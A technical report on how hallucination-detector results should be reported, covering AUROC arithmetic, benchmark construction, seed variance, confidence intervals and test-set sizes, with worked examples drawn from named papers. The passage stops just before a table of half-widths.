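# Reporting standards for hallucination-detector benchmarks: seeds, sample sizes and declared failures

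## What does an AUC claim about a hallucination detector say?

A hallucination detector is a method that scores each answer from a language model by how likely it is to be false or unsupported. Researchers want automatic detectors because a model's false statements read as fluently as its true ones, and people cannot check every answer by hand. Developers usually summarize a detector's quality with one number per dataset, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC, often just AUC). It ranges from 0 to 1, and random guessing gives about 0.5. To judge how far to trust an AUC, or to compare it with another detector's, a reader also needs to know the spread over repeated runs, the number and mix of examples, and the datasets on which the detector failed.

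### Hallucinations and detectors

A hallucination is a statement by a language model that is false, or that its source text does not support. Benchmarks differ in which of these they test for, so two benchmarks can give the same answer opposite labels. *Lynx* (Ravi, Mielczarek and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes answers that are unfaithful to a supplied document (intrinsic hallucinations) from answers that contradict facts about the world (extrinsic hallucinations), and tests only for the former. An answer that faithfully repeats a mistake in the document therefore counts as correct. *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) also judges answers against a supplied text, and counts a detail missing from that text, such as the name of a local officer, as a hallucination even though it may well be true. *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models* (Bouchard and Chauhan, 2025) tests whether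 the content is factual.

A detector receives a question and an answer, sometimes also the source text or the model's internals, and returns a number. Some detectors score single sentences or facts, but in most work they score the whole answer, according to *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that runs 16 detectors under one protocol.

Five kinds of detector are common. Token-probability methods use the probabilities the model assigned to its own words. One such measure is perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log probability, which rises as the words become less probable. Repeated-sampling methods run the same question through the model several times and measure how inconsistent the answers are. Probes are small classifiers trained on labelled examples to distinguish hallucinated from correct answers using the model's internal activations. Source-comparison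 methods estimate whether a given text supports or contradicts the answer. Judge methods use a second language model to evaluate the answer, given the question. For example, Lynx, which Ravi and colleagues fine-tuned from Meta's Llama 3, outputs PASS or FAIL with an explanation.

Papers define the labels for these families differently. OpenHalDet uses "white-box" to mean access to internal activations, while Bouchard and Chauhan use it to mean access to token probabilities. Their scores are also reversed, with high values indicating confidence in the answer, so a reader has to flip them before comparing.

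### The ROC curve and the area under it

The user picks a threshold and flags every answer that scores above it as hallucinated. Each threshold gives a true positive rate, the share of hallucinated answers that the detector flags, and a false positive rate, the share of correct answers that it flags. The ROC curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate across all thresholds, and AUROC is the area under that curve.

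The same quantity has a plainer reading. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen hallucinated answer scores higher than a randomly chosen correct one, with ties counting half. For *m* hallucinated answers with scores *hᵢ* and *n* correct answers with scores *cⱼ*:

AUROC = (number of pairs with *hᵢ* > *cⱼ* + ½ × number of pairs with *hᵢ* = *cⱼ*) / (*m* × *n*)

If a detector gives three hallucinated answers scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and four correct answers scores of 0.8, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, there are 3 × 4 = 12 pairs of one hallucinated and one correct answer. The hallucination at 0.9 outscores all four correct answers, and the other two each outscore all but the one at 0.8. Ten pairs are in the right order, so AUROC is 10/12, or 0.83. The area under the ROC curve is the same. As the threshold falls, the true positive rate rises to 1/3 at 0.9, the false positive rate rises to 1/4 at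 0.8, and the true positive rate rises to 2/3 at 0.7 and 1 at 0.4. It stays at 1 while the false positive rate rises from 1/4 to 1, so the area is 1/4 × 1/3 + 3/4 × 1 = 10/12.

An AUC below 0.5 means that the score tends to rank the pairs backwards. In *Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026), the similarity between source text and answer, used alone as a score, had an AUC of only about 0.38. The paper calls this near-random, but reversing the score's sign would raise the AUC to about 0.62 (1 − 0.38).

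A judge that returns only PASS or FAIL produces many tied scores. If it flags 80% of the hallucinated answers and passes 90% of the correct ones, its AUROC is the average of the two rates, 0.85. Because the judge has only one operating point, the AUROC adds no information beyond those two rates.

AUROC is undefined when every answer in the test set has the same label, because there are no pairs of hallucinated and non-hallucinated answers to compare and the formula divides zero by zero. This can easily happen with small samples from a good model. In the data of Niu and colleagues, GPT-4 hallucinated in 48 of its 989 answers to questions, so a random draw of 20 of those answers would contain no hallucination about 37% of the time (calculated from those counts). The right entry in a results table is then "undefined", because 0.5 or 0 would report a measurement that was never made.

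AUROC also doesn't measure the false alarm rate at the threshold a user will set. In the example above, a threshold of 0.85 catches one hallucination in three and flags no correct answers. A threshold of 0.35 catches all three and flags one correct answer in four, while a threshold of 0.15 flags three correct answers in four. The AUROC is 0.83 whichever threshold the user chooses. Two detectors with the same AUROC can also differ greatly in usefulness. Suppose that detector A scores 60% of hallucinations above every correct answer, with the rest scattered evenly among the correct answers. Detector B scores 60% of correct answers below every hallucination, with the rest scattered evenly among the hallucinations. Both have an AUROC of 0.80, but a user who can tolerate false alarms on 5% of correct answers catches 62% of hallucinations with A and 12.5% with B.

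A good ranking also doesn't make the score a probability. Halving every score in the worked example leaves the order and the AUROC unchanged, but a user with a threshold of 0.5 would then catch nothing. *HalluScan* (2026) reports this difference between ranking and calibration in real detectors. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. The method listed as SemE had the best calibration, with an average gap of 0.083 after its scores were corrected, but its AUROC was 0.527, hardly better than guessing. The method listed as SC had the second-highest AUROC, 0.638, and a calibration gap of 0.372.

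### The datasets behind the number

An AUC claim also names a dataset, but readers can learn less from the name than they might expect. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023) separates benchmarks that measure how much models hallucinate from benchmarks that test detectors. Detector developers use both kinds, as well as ordinary question datasets. Six datasets come up repeatedly.

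Most of *HaluEval* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) is synthetic. The researchers took questions, dialogues and news articles from three older datasets (HotpotQA, OpenDialKG and CNN/Daily Mail) and told ChatGPT to write a plausible but wrong counterpart to each correct text. ChatGPT wrote two candidates and then selected the more convincing one. For the question of which US highway gives access to Zilpo Road, the right answer is Highway 60 and the hallucinated one is Highway 70. Every counterpart produced this way is labelled as hallucinated, so a method may be able to predict the label from traces of the procedure without detecting hallucinations. A smaller part of HaluEval consists of real ChatGPT replies to user queries, each labelled by three people. The researchers kept only the queries on which three sampled replies differed most, so the share of hallucinations in this part does not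 estimate how often ChatGPT hallucinates in general.

TruthfulQA was designed to test language models rather than detectors. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, wrote questions that some people answer falsely because of a common misconception, and supplied true and false reference answers to each. A detector can be tested on it in two ways. Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *PARALLAX*, a re-examination of 22 detection methods, used the reference answers themselves, 817 true and 817 false. OpenHalDet instead has a language model answer the questions and labels its answers. Although both tests go by the name TruthfulQA, the first measures how well a detector separates true from false sentences that people wrote, while the second measures how well it finds a model's own mistakes. The reference answers are also open to dispute, since an outside checker disagreed with 7% of a sample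 of 100.

RAGTruth contains answers that models gave under ordinary instructions. Niu and colleagues had six models answer everyday questions from retrieved passages, describe businesses from structured data and summarise news. Two annotators marked the unsupported parts of each answer. They agreed on whether an answer had any unsupported parts for 91.8% of answers, and larger disagreements went to a third review.

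TriviaQA and NQ-Open contain no hallucinations. In *TriviaQA*, Joshi, Choi and colleagues (2017) gathered questions and answers from 14 trivia and quiz-league websites, along with documents that contain the answers. In *Latent Retrieval for Weakly Supervised Open Domain Question Answering*, Lee, Chang and Toutanova (2019) created NQ-Open by taking real Google queries from the Natural Questions dataset, keeping those with answers of at most five tokens, and discarding the accompanying documents. To test a detector on either dataset, researchers must first have a model answer the questions and then decide which answers are wrong.

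The rule for labelling answers as correct or hallucinated can change the result more than the choice of detector does. One common rule uses ROUGE, which measures how many words an answer shares with the reference; another uses a judge model to decide whether the two agree. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compared the two rules and found that the AUROC of perplexity on NQ-Open fell by as much as 45.9%, for the Mistral model, when the judge replaced ROUGE. The paper also compared both rules with human ratings and found that the judge matched them more closely. The treatment of refusals also matters. In OpenHalDet, Li and colleagues use GPT-4o-mini to sort answers into correct, hallucinated and abstaining, and drop the abstentions before computing AUROC. TruthfulQA's definition of truthfulness counts "I don't know" as true.

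HaluBench, which Ravi and colleagues published with Lynx, combines six sources. For four of them (FinanceBench, DROP, COVID-QA and PubMedQA), they took the correct reference answers and had GPT-4o subtly alter some so that the document no longer supported them. The fifth, the question-answering part of HaluEval, pairs correct answers with incorrect ones written by ChatGPT. Only the sixth, 900 test answers from RAGTruth, consists of text that models produced without being told to make errors, and it makes up about 6% of the benchmark (own calculation). Hussain and Kantarcioglu describe HaluBench as freely generated and use it as one of their two "live-generation" benchmarks, but the Lynx paper, the primary source on how HaluBench was built, does not support that description. Because HaluBench includes material from HaluEval and RAGTruth, good results on all three benchmarks should not be counted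 as three independent successes.

| Dataset | Size as published | What a detector scores | Share hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval, synthetic part | 30,000 hallucinated texts with correct counterparts | Correct texts and ChatGPT's counterparts | 50% if both of each pair enter |
| HaluEval, human-labelled part | 5,000 replies | ChatGPT's replies | 19.5% |
| TruthfulQA | 817 questions | Reference answers or new model answers | Depends on the test's design |
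| RAGTruth | 17,790 answers | Answers of six models | 43.1% |
| TriviaQA | about 95,000 question-answer pairs | New model answers | Depends on the answering model |
| NQ-Open | 3,610 test questions | New model answers | Depends on the answering model |
| HaluBench | about 15,000 answers | Mostly reference answers and altered copies | About half; 17.8% in the RAGTruth part (arithmetic) |

### Base rate, split and seed

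The last column of the table gives the base rate, the share of answers in a dataset that are hallucinated. It varies widely even within RAGTruth, where it is 29.1% for question answering and 68.6% for descriptions of businesses. It also varies by model, with GPT-4 hallucinating in 406 of its 2,965 answers and Mistral's 7B model in 1,953.

AUROC compares hallucinated and correct answers in pairs, so a change in the base rate of hallucination alone does not raise or lower it, although having few answers of either kind makes the estimate less certain. The base rate matters a great deal to users, however, because it affects what share of the flags are wrong. Suppose that, at a given threshold, a detector flags 90% of hallucinations and 10% of correct answers. If half of 1,000 answers are hallucinated, it raises 450 correct flags and 50 false ones. If only 5% are hallucinated, roughly GPT-4's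 rate on the RAGTruth questions, the same detector raises 45 correct flags and 95 false ones, so about two in three flags are wrong.

Niu and colleagues' results for GPT-4-turbo as a judge show this effect in practice. On question answering, it caught 90.6% of the hallucinated answers, but only 33.2% of the answers it flagged were hallucinated. On the business descriptions, it caught every hallucinated one, and 64.3% of its flags were correct. Flagging every description would have done about as well, since 68.6% of the descriptions in the whole corpus contain hallucinations.

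Detectors that learn from labelled examples, especially probes, also need a split between a training set and a held-out test set, on which researchers compute AUROC. Hussain and Kantarcioglu hold out 20% of each dataset, stratified by label so that both parts have the same base rate. For the datasets from which they use 500 examples, 20% is 100 test examples. RAGTruth has six answers to every prompt, so a split by answer could put the same question and source text in both sets. Niu and colleagues split by prompt instead, reserving 450 prompts for testing. This gives the 2,700 test answers that *LUMINA* (2025), a later detector paper, lists for the dataset.

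A seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a run. Depending on the detector, these choices include which examples enter the sample, how they are split into training and test sets, a classifier's starting values, and the wording of the replies that a repeated-sampling method draws. Running the same code with a different seed gives a different AUROC. Even for a detector that needs no training, the AUROC depends on the seed if its developers tested it on a random subset of a dataset.

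### The bare claim

Suppose, then, that the maker of a detector publishes the line "AUC 0.95 on dataset X". It means that in 95% of the pairs that one can form from the maker's test examples, the hallucinated answer scored higher than the correct one (ties counting half). Actual papers often give more. *Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, for instance, states the size of the test set, 4,500 samples, beside its best AUROC of 0.978 on HaluEval. From the bare line a reader cannot tell:

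- which answers the detector scored: reference answers, altered copies, or the output of some model, and in that case which model;
- who or what labelled them, by which definition of hallucination, and what became of refusals;
- how many examples there were and how many of them were hallucinated, and so whether 0.95 could as easily have been 0.90;
- whether the maker used the whole dataset, its official test split or a private sample (RAGTruth appears with 2,700 test answers in LUMINA, 900 in HaluBench and 500 examples before the split in PARALLAX);
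- whether the detector learned from the same dataset, and whether the same questions turned up in training and test;
- if 0.95 comes from a single run, from the average of several seeds or from the best of them;
- how many correct answers the detector would flag at any threshold a user might choose;
- what a trivial score, such as the length of the answer, would reach on the same examples;
- on which other datasets the maker tried the detector, and what happened there.

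## What does a three-seed mean show, and what does it leave out?

A developer who runs an evaluation three times with different seeds can report "AUC 0.95 ± 0.02 (three seeds)" instead of "AUC 0.95". The 0.95 is then the average of three AUCs. The ± usually shows the standard deviation, which measures how far single runs scatter around their average, but it can also show the standard error of the average or half the width of a confidence interval. With three runs, a standard deviation of 0.02 gives a 95% confidence interval of about ±0.05 around the average, while a standard error of 0.02 gives about ±0.09 (own calculation). Readers need to know which quantity follows the ± and what differed between the runs.

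### What a seed can change

A new seed can change which examples are used, how they are split, a probe's starting weights, the order in which the probe sees its training examples, and the replies that a repeated-sampling detector compares. If the model answers the questions again, the answers being tested also change, and some may get different labels. A judge model may also pass an answer on one run and fail it on the next, which changes the scores if the judge is the detector and the labels if it does the labelling.

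Benchmark makers rarely have to vary all of these, and a reported spread covers only what they did vary. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), a study of biases that language models do not mention, states what its robustness test varied. The test used three seeds to regenerate the wording of the test inputs, while the model under test, Gemma 3 12B, ran at temperature 0, where a model always picks its most probable next word. The estimated biases had an average standard deviation of 0.64 percentage points across seeds. That figure measures only the effect of rewording. The model's own randomness at an ordinary temperature could add to the spread, but this test does not measure by how much.

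Some detectors' scores don't vary with the seed. For example, if perplexity is computed on stored answers with stored labels, three runs on a fixed test set give identical AUCs and a standard deviation of zero. An entry of "± 0.000" would be correct, but the AUC could still change a good deal on another set of questions. The size of that error depends on the number of test examples.

### The arithmetic of three runs

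Suppose a probe reaches AUCs of 0.86, 0.88 and 0.93 with three seeds (invented numbers). The average is 0.89. The runs deviate from it by −0.03, −0.01 and +0.04, so the standard deviation is

s = √((0.03² + 0.01² + 0.04²) / 2) = 0.036

The sum of squared deviations is divided by two, one less than the number of runs, because measuring deviations from the runs' own average tends to understate the spread. Dividing by three instead gives a standard deviation of 0.029. Papers don't always state which divisor they use, and with three runs, dividing by two gives a standard deviation 22% larger.

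The standard error of the average is s/√3, or 0.021. With many runs, a 95% interval would extend 1.96 standard errors to each side. With three, the estimate of s is itself so uncertain that the multiplier rises to 4.30, the value from Student's t distribution with two degrees of freedom:

0.89 ± 4.30 × 0.036 / √3 = 0.89 ± 0.09

The 95% interval runs from 0.80 to 0.98. Its half-width is about 2.5 times the standard deviation, so a reader who takes "0.89 ± 0.036" for a 95% interval is far too confident. The range within one standard deviation of a three-run average covers the true average in only about 77% of cases.

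The standard deviation is even harder to estimate. With three runs, the 95% interval for the true value, σ, runs from about 0.5 to 6.3 times the observed value, s, which here means from 0.019 to 0.23. Three similar AUCs are therefore weak evidence that a detector is stable. The table gives the same quantities for other numbers of runs. All its entries are this report's own calculations and assume independent, normally distributed AUCs.

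| Runs | Half-width of the 95% interval for the average | 95% interval for the true standard deviation | Average lead of the best run over the true average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.0 s | 0.45 s to 32 s | 0.56 σ |
| 3 | 2.5 s | 0.52 s to 6.3 s | 0.85 σ |
| 5 | 1.2 s | 0.60 s to 2.9 s | 1.16 σ |
| 10 | 0.72 s | 0.69 s to 1.8 s | 1.54 σ |
| 20 | 0.47 s | 0.76 s to 1.5 s | 1.87 σ |

The assumption that AUCs are normally distributed fails near the top of the scale. AUCs of 0.93, 0.96 and 0.99 give an interval from 0.89 to 1.03, but an AUC cannot exceed 1.

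Few papers report the results of individual runs, which makes it hard to check these formulas on real detectors. *BEACON* (Bera, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports them for its own detector, which combines 31 measurements of how a model's answers vary. The AUCs for five seeds are 0.7940, 0.8152, 0.8108, 0.8171 and 0.8245, summarised as 0.8123 ± 0.0102. The 0.0102 is a standard deviation calculated by dividing the sum of squared deviations by five; dividing by four gives 0.0114. The standard deviation from only three of these seeds depends heavily on which three are chosen, ranging from 0.003 to 0.016 across the ten possible sets (own calculation).

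BEACON's summary line gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.7632 to 0.8251 beside the five-seed average, but Bera and colleagues calculated that interval from the seed-42 run alone, by resampling its test examples. That run scored lowest of the five, so the interval centres on 0.7940, below the average. By the formula above, the interval for the five-seed average is 0.798 to 0.826.

Comparing two detectors requires less precision in each average if both run on the same seeds. Suppose a second probe scores 0.84, 0.87 and 0.91 on the same three splits as the first. The two averages are 0.017 apart, and each has an interval of roughly ±0.09. But the first probe leads by 0.02, 0.01 and 0.02, with a standard deviation of 0.006. The interval for the average lead is 0.002 to 0.031, which excludes zero. Readers can do this calculation only if the paper reports the AUC for each seed.

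### How researchers established the problem

Reruns of older language systems first showed that changing the seed can change which system scores higher. Ma and Hovy had reported an F1 score of 91.21% for a neural network that finds names in text, against 90.94% for a rival by Lample and colleagues, and had concluded that theirs was significantly better. F1 combines the share of flagged names that are right with the share of true names found. In *Reporting Score Distributions Makes a Difference*, Reimers and Gurevych (2017) reran the first system 86 times and the second 41 times, changing only the seed. Ma and Hovy's system had the lower median, 90.64% against 90.81%, and its best rerun scored 91.00%, below the published 91.21%.

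Reimers and Gurevych trained 1,830 network configurations twice each, with different seeds. The two scores usually differed by less than one point, but in one extreme case a configuration scored 82.5% with one seed and 74.3% with the other.

Results still vary with the seed when the model is large and pretrained. Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020), in *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, trained Google's BERT 2,100 times on four text-classification tasks. They set separate seeds for the last layer's starting weights and the order of the training data, and ran every combination. The two seeds contributed about equally to the variation in scores. The total standard deviation was 0.061, 0.069 and 0.101 on the three small tasks and 0.0028 on the large one, each on that task's own measure.

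On the small tasks, some runs failed outright and scored about the same as always guessing the most common label. The distribution of scores therefore had two peaks, which the t interval doesn't allow for. If one run in five fails this way, there is a 51% chance (own calculation) that none of three runs will fail, and the report will then show a high average with a small spread.

Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, measured each source of variation separately. On five tasks, from image recognition to protein binding, they reran each training procedure 200 times per source while holding the other sources fixed. Redrawing the data caused the most variance. Changing the starting weights, which most papers vary, generally caused less than half as much. They also repeated the search for good training settings, such as the learning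 rate, which added about as much variance on average as changing the starting weights.

One of the five tasks could not be made fully reproducible even with every seed fixed, and results changed with different graphics processors or software versions. A fixed seed can make a run repeatable only on the same machine and software, and even there it doesn't always work.

They then simulated comparisons between two methods to see how often common decision rules give the wrong answer. Comparing one run of each method missed about 75% of real improvements and gave about 10% false positives. Averaging 50 runs, while still requiring a lead as large as a typical published one, reduced false positives to under 5% but missed about 90% of real improvements. A test based on how often one method beats the other missed only about 30%, with about 5% false positives. Averaging over seeds therefore helps little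 unless the required lead also depends on how much results vary between runs.

These three studies show that changing the seed can reverse a ranking and that the data usually matter more than the starting weights. None of them tested a hallucination detector, so their standard deviations do not apply to probe AUCs.

### Runs that share a pool of examples

The interval for three runs assumes the runs are independent. Suppose a maker has 500 labelled answers and each seed holds out a random 20% for testing, as Hussain and Kantarcioglu do. Two test sets of 100 answers will share 20 on average, and two training sets of 400 will share 320. If the 500 answers are unusually easy, all three AUCs will be too high, and the spread between them will not reveal this.

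The interval describes the average AUC over all possible splits of those 500 answers, because the splits are independent random draws once the answers are fixed. It is too narrow for performance on new questions of the same kind, which is what most readers care about.

Bouthillier and colleagues give the formula for the variance of an average of *k* runs whose results have an average correlation ρ:

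variance of the average = σ²/k + ((k − 1)/k) × ρσ²

When runs are positively correlated, adding seeds cannot reduce the variance of their mean below ρσ², where σ² is the variance of a single run and ρ is the correlation between runs. With a correlation of 0.5, the mean of three runs is only as precise as the mean of 1.5 independent runs, and even a million runs are equivalent to about two. The observed spread is also too small because it doesn't include variation that the runs share. For three runs with a correlation of 0.5, the true standard error is about twice the usual estimate, s/√3, where s is the sample standard deviation (own calculation).

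In one set of experiments, the mean of any number of runs that varied only the starting weights was never more reliable than the mean of about two fully independent runs. Also varying the data and the other random choices in training raised that limit to between 2 and 100 independent runs, depending on the task.

Detector evaluations can also be designed so that trials share test data. *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition* (Sharma, Sayem and Ibrahim, 2026) presents LOTUS, a probe that compresses a model's activations before classifying them. Each model answered every question ten times. In each of five trials, the evaluation made a new split of the questions with at least one correct answer, using 75% for training and 25% for testing. It put the questions that the model never answered correctly in the test set every time. Every trial therefore tested the detectors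 on the same block of hallucinated answers, so the spread across trials does not reflect the chance involved in which questions fell into that block.

### Choosing the best run

Reporting the highest AUC from three seeds overstates the true mean by about 0.85 standard deviations on average, and reporting the highest from ten overstates it by about 1.5. With a standard deviation of 0.036, as in the invented example, that adds 0.03 and 0.055 to the AUC without any change to the detector. Larger searches inflate the result further. To show how misleading such comparisons can be, Dodge and colleagues kept the best of several hundred BERT runs per task, changing only the seeds. On one task, they beat previously published results for the same model by about seven points.

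Picking the best seed is not necessarily cheating, because users can download a trained probe, and its maker may reasonably ship the best one. Dodge and colleagues found that some starting weights worked better than others, even across tasks. But a high score can also come from a lucky draw of test examples, which doesn't make the shipped probe any better. The maker therefore has to choose the probe on validation data and then measure its AUC on examples that played no part in the choice. The gain may then be small. When Reimers and Gurevych chose the run of Lample's system with the best validation score, it scored 90.31% on the test set, below that system's median. The run with the second-best validation score reached 91.00%.

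A paper can report a mean over all its seeds and still base its main comparisons on a selected run. BEACON's table gives a five-seed mean of 0.8123 for LightGBM, but the improvements it emphasises are calculated from 0.8249, the best single run, which used a different classifier, XGBoost. Those improvements are 0.2298 over semantic entropy (a repeated-sampling method) and 0.2457 over another consistency method. Calculated from the mean, they are 0.2172 and 0.2331. The difference of 0.0126 hardly matters here because the rival methods are so far behind, but it would decide the ranking between two detectors 0.01 apart.

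Probes give a maker another chance to select a favourable result, since one can be fitted at every layer of a model. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) reports each probe's AUROC at the layer with the highest three-seed mean. If a model had 32 equally good layers with independent errors, the highest of their three-seed means would lie about 1.2 single-run standard deviations above the true value (own calculation). The real gain is probably smaller because neighbouring layers have similar activations, and selection does not inflate the result if the maker picks the layer on validation data. The paper's linear probes and slightly more complex ones differ by at most 0.01, so even a small gain from selection could affect the comparison. Its conclusion that the two perform about equally well is still safer than a claim that either is better.

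### Measured spreads in recent detectors

In recent detector papers, the spread between runs ranges from negligible to larger than the differences being compared. Sharma and colleagues compared LOTUS with two other trained detectors on four question datasets and two language models. Over five trials, the standard deviations ranged from 0.10 to 5.80 AUROC points (hundredths of the 0-to-1 scale). None exceeded 0.5 points on TriviaQA, which has nearly 10,000 questions. On NQ-Open with the Qwen2.5 model, they were between 2.2 and 5.8 points, which Sharma and colleagues attribute partly to the small number of questions the model could answer.

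In that setting, LOTUS scored 79.29 ± 5.24 and its closest rival, ACT-ViT, 79.11 ± 5.80. The paper counts this 0.18-point lead among the six settings, out of eight, where LOTUS has the higher AUROC. The interval around either average is at least ±6 points, so the figures are no evidence that LOTUS is better there. On TyDiQA-GP with the same model, the lead is 5.04 points, with standard deviations below 2. Even if the shared splits are ignored and the trials treated as independent, the interval for that lead is about 2.5 to 7.6 points (own calculation), which excludes zero. The paper reports no spread for the six methods that need no labelled training data, although their AUROCs are also averages over five trials and would vary with the test questions.

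Other papers report much steadier probes. *When Answers Stray from Questions* (2026) tests a probe that isolates the part of an answer's representation unrelated to the question. Over seeds 42 to 46, its standard deviations were typically below 0.4 points on three familiar datasets. The paper attributes this variation to random initialisation and training noise, so its figures don't contradict the five-point spreads on NQ-Open, where each trial used different questions. An older probe, SAPLMA, varied noticeably more when the researchers trained it on other data and tested it on biomedical questions.

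*Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection* (Zhang, Gotti and colleagues, 2025) tests whether data on how often a question's or answer's words occur in the model's training data improves hallucination detection. It repeats each test with five seeds and reports accuracy on equal numbers of hallucinated and correct answers. In the main results, the standard deviations were between 0.008 and 0.026 on TriviaQA and CoQA, and between 0.057 and 0.141 on NQ-Open. The printed averages on NQ-Open are consistent with five test sets of about 33 answers each (own inference), and such small test sets would explain most of the spread on that dataset.

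The paper's strongest improvements are on NQ-Open, the dataset with the least reliable numbers. The gain from adding word-frequency features to a decision tree looks solid, because accuracy rose from 0.552 to 0.733, more than the variation between seeds would easily explain. With a neural network, accuracy rose from 0.546 to 0.588, but both figures had standard deviations above 0.10, so five runs are too few to distinguish this gain from no gain.

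All of these studies changed the training or the split. *The Detectability Gap* (2026) instead had a model answer the same prompts repeatedly. For 50 prompts per dataset, it compared estimates of the model's agreement with itself from three sampled answers with estimates from eighteen. A single draw of three differed from the eighteen-answer estimate by about 0.14 on average. Averaging over many draws of three reduced the difference to about 0.009, but that average uses far more than three answers, so it doesn't show the error to expect from three seeds. When hallucinated prompts were classified by how consistently the model repeated its errors, about 79% received the same class with three seeds as with eighteen. The paper cautions that its analysis does not show three seeds to be enough in general.

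### More seeds, cross-validation or fresh answers

The usual objection to repeated runs is the compute they need, and this is a reasonable concern for a large judge model, where three sets of verdicts take three times as much compute as one. For probes and small classifiers, most of the compute usually goes into producing the answers and reading out activations, and developers can store both for reuse. BEACON needs 28 to 30 model calls for each of its 7,617 questions, well over 200,000 in total, but refitting its classifier on a new split needs no further calls. However, the spread over these refits leaves out the randomness of the stored answers.

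Bouthillier and colleagues found that a hundred runs took 1,070 hours with a new search for training settings each time, but 21 hours when every run reused one set of settings. With the settings fixed, varying every other random choice took no longer than varying the starting weights alone. A maker who has time for ten fits should therefore change both the data split and the starting weights each time.

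Three seeds can expose a detector whose AUC jumps by five points from seed to seed, and they can confirm a lead that is several times the spread, but they can't establish a small lead. If two detectors are equally good, there is a one in four chance that one or the other will win on all three seeds. With five seeds, that chance falls to one in sixteen, and the interval around the average is half as wide for the same standard deviation. If all the seeds draw on the same pool of examples, seeds beyond about the tenth mostly reduce a part of the error that was already small.

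Cross-validation uses such a pool more evenly. The maker divides it into, for example, five parts and trains five times, testing on a different part each time, so each example is tested once. Bera and colleagues evaluated BEACON this way within each dataset and found standard deviations from 0.014 on TriviaQA to 0.074 on SQuAD 2.0, compared with 0.010 across seeds on all the datasets combined. But any two of the five training sets share three quarters of their examples, and Bouthillier and colleagues warn that this overlap makes cross-validation understate the variance. They prefer to draw each training set from the pool with replacement and test on the examples left out. The maker can repeat this procedure as often as needed.

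Neither method covers the randomness of the answers themselves, which can only be measured by having the model answer each question several times. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates the variance of an average score into a part from the choice of questions and a part from the sampling of answers. In his example, with right-or-wrong scores and questions of evenly spread difficulty, two answers per question instead of one cut the total variance by a third, and four cut it by half. No number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. AUROC is not an average over questions, so these fractions don't transfer exactly to detectors, but repeated answers still cannot make up for too few questions. Ten answers to one question also don't count as ten independent examples, so Sharma and colleagues kept all the answers to a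 question on the same side of the split.

Miller advises against setting the temperature to 0 to avoid generating extra answers, even though this removes the spread between seeds that comes from sampling. In one of his examples, the lower temperature makes every uncertain answer consistently right or consistently wrong, and triples the variance that resampling cannot remove. Another problem for a detector is that the model's answers at temperature 0 may contain different hallucinations from those its users see at the ordinary setting.

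## How many examples per dataset does an AUC claim need?

For an AUROC of about 0.80, a 95% confidence interval of ±0.05 requires about 300 test examples, half of them hallucinated. An interval of ±0.02 requires about 1,900, and one of ±0.01 about 7,500 (own calculation, from the formula below). If hallucinations are rare, the totals are much higher. Extra seeds cannot replace these examples, because runs on the same test set share the sampling error from that set.

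Such an interval applies to one trained detector with fixed labels and accounts only for the random sampling of test examples. Variation between training runs adds further uncertainty.

### The standard error of an AUROC

AUROC compares every hallucinated answer with every correct one, so 50 answers of each kind give 2,500 comparisons. These comparisons are not independent, because each answer appears in 50 of them, and a single hallucination with a very low score can be ranked wrongly in nearly all of its 50. The 95% interval for an AUROC of 0.80 therefore has a half-width of about 0.087, more than five times the 0.016 that independent comparisons would give.

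The sampling error in AUROC has two parts, because another test set would contain different hallucinated answers and different correct answers. Each hallucinated answer has a win rate, the share of correct answers it outscores. Each correct answer has a loss rate, the share of hallucinated answers that outscore it. The average win rate and the average loss rate both equal the AUROC. For *m* hallucinated and *n* correct answers, the variance of the AUROC is roughly the variance of the win rates divided by *m*, plus the variance of the loss rates divided by *n*.

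The earlier example had three hallucinated and four correct answers and an AUROC of 0.83. Its win rates are 1, 0.75 and 0.75, with a variance of 0.021, and its loss rates are 0.33, 1, 1 and 1, with a variance of 0.111. The standard error is

SE = √(0.021/3 + 0.111/4) = 0.19

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the estimate, from 0.47 to 1.20. It includes 0.5, the AUC of guessing, so these seven answers don't show that the detector does better. An AUC can't exceed 1, so the upper end is a sign that the method needs more data.

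Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, gave radiologists a formula that also works before any data exist. With θ for the true AUROC, it reads

SE = √( [θ(1 − θ) + (m − 1)(Q₁ − θ²) + (n − 1)(Q₂ − θ²)] / (m × n) )

Q₁ is the probability that two randomly chosen hallucinated answers both outscore one randomly chosen correct answer. Q₂ is the probability that one hallucinated answer outscores two correct ones. Q₂ − θ² is the variance of the win rates, and Q₁ − θ² is the variance of the loss rates. The formula therefore reduces to the two-part sum above for large *m* and *n*.

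A researcher who already has scores can estimate Q₁ and Q₂ by counting. For planning, Hanley and McNeil assume that both kinds of score follow exponential distributions, which makes Q₁ = θ/(2 − θ) and Q₂ = 2θ²/(1 + θ). They found that the standard error hardly changed when they used normal or gamma distributions instead. For areas of 0.80 or more, the exponential assumption gave a slightly conservative estimate.

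For θ = 0.80 and 50 answers of each kind, Q₁ is 0.667 and Q₂ is 0.711. The sum in square brackets is 0.16 + 49 × 0.0267 + 49 × 0.0711 = 4.95. Dividing by 2,500 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.0445, and 1.96 times that is 0.087.

Hanley and McNeil tried the formula on one reader's ratings of CT images from 109 patients, 51 of whom had an abnormality. Counting Q₁ and Q₂ from the ratings gave a standard error of 0.032, the exponential shortcut gave 0.031, and a full statistical model of the ratings gave 0.030. Anyone who knows only a detector's AUROC and the two class counts can therefore calculate a usable interval when a paper doesn't report one.

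### Half-widths for common test sizes

The table applies the formula with the exponential shortcut (own calculations).
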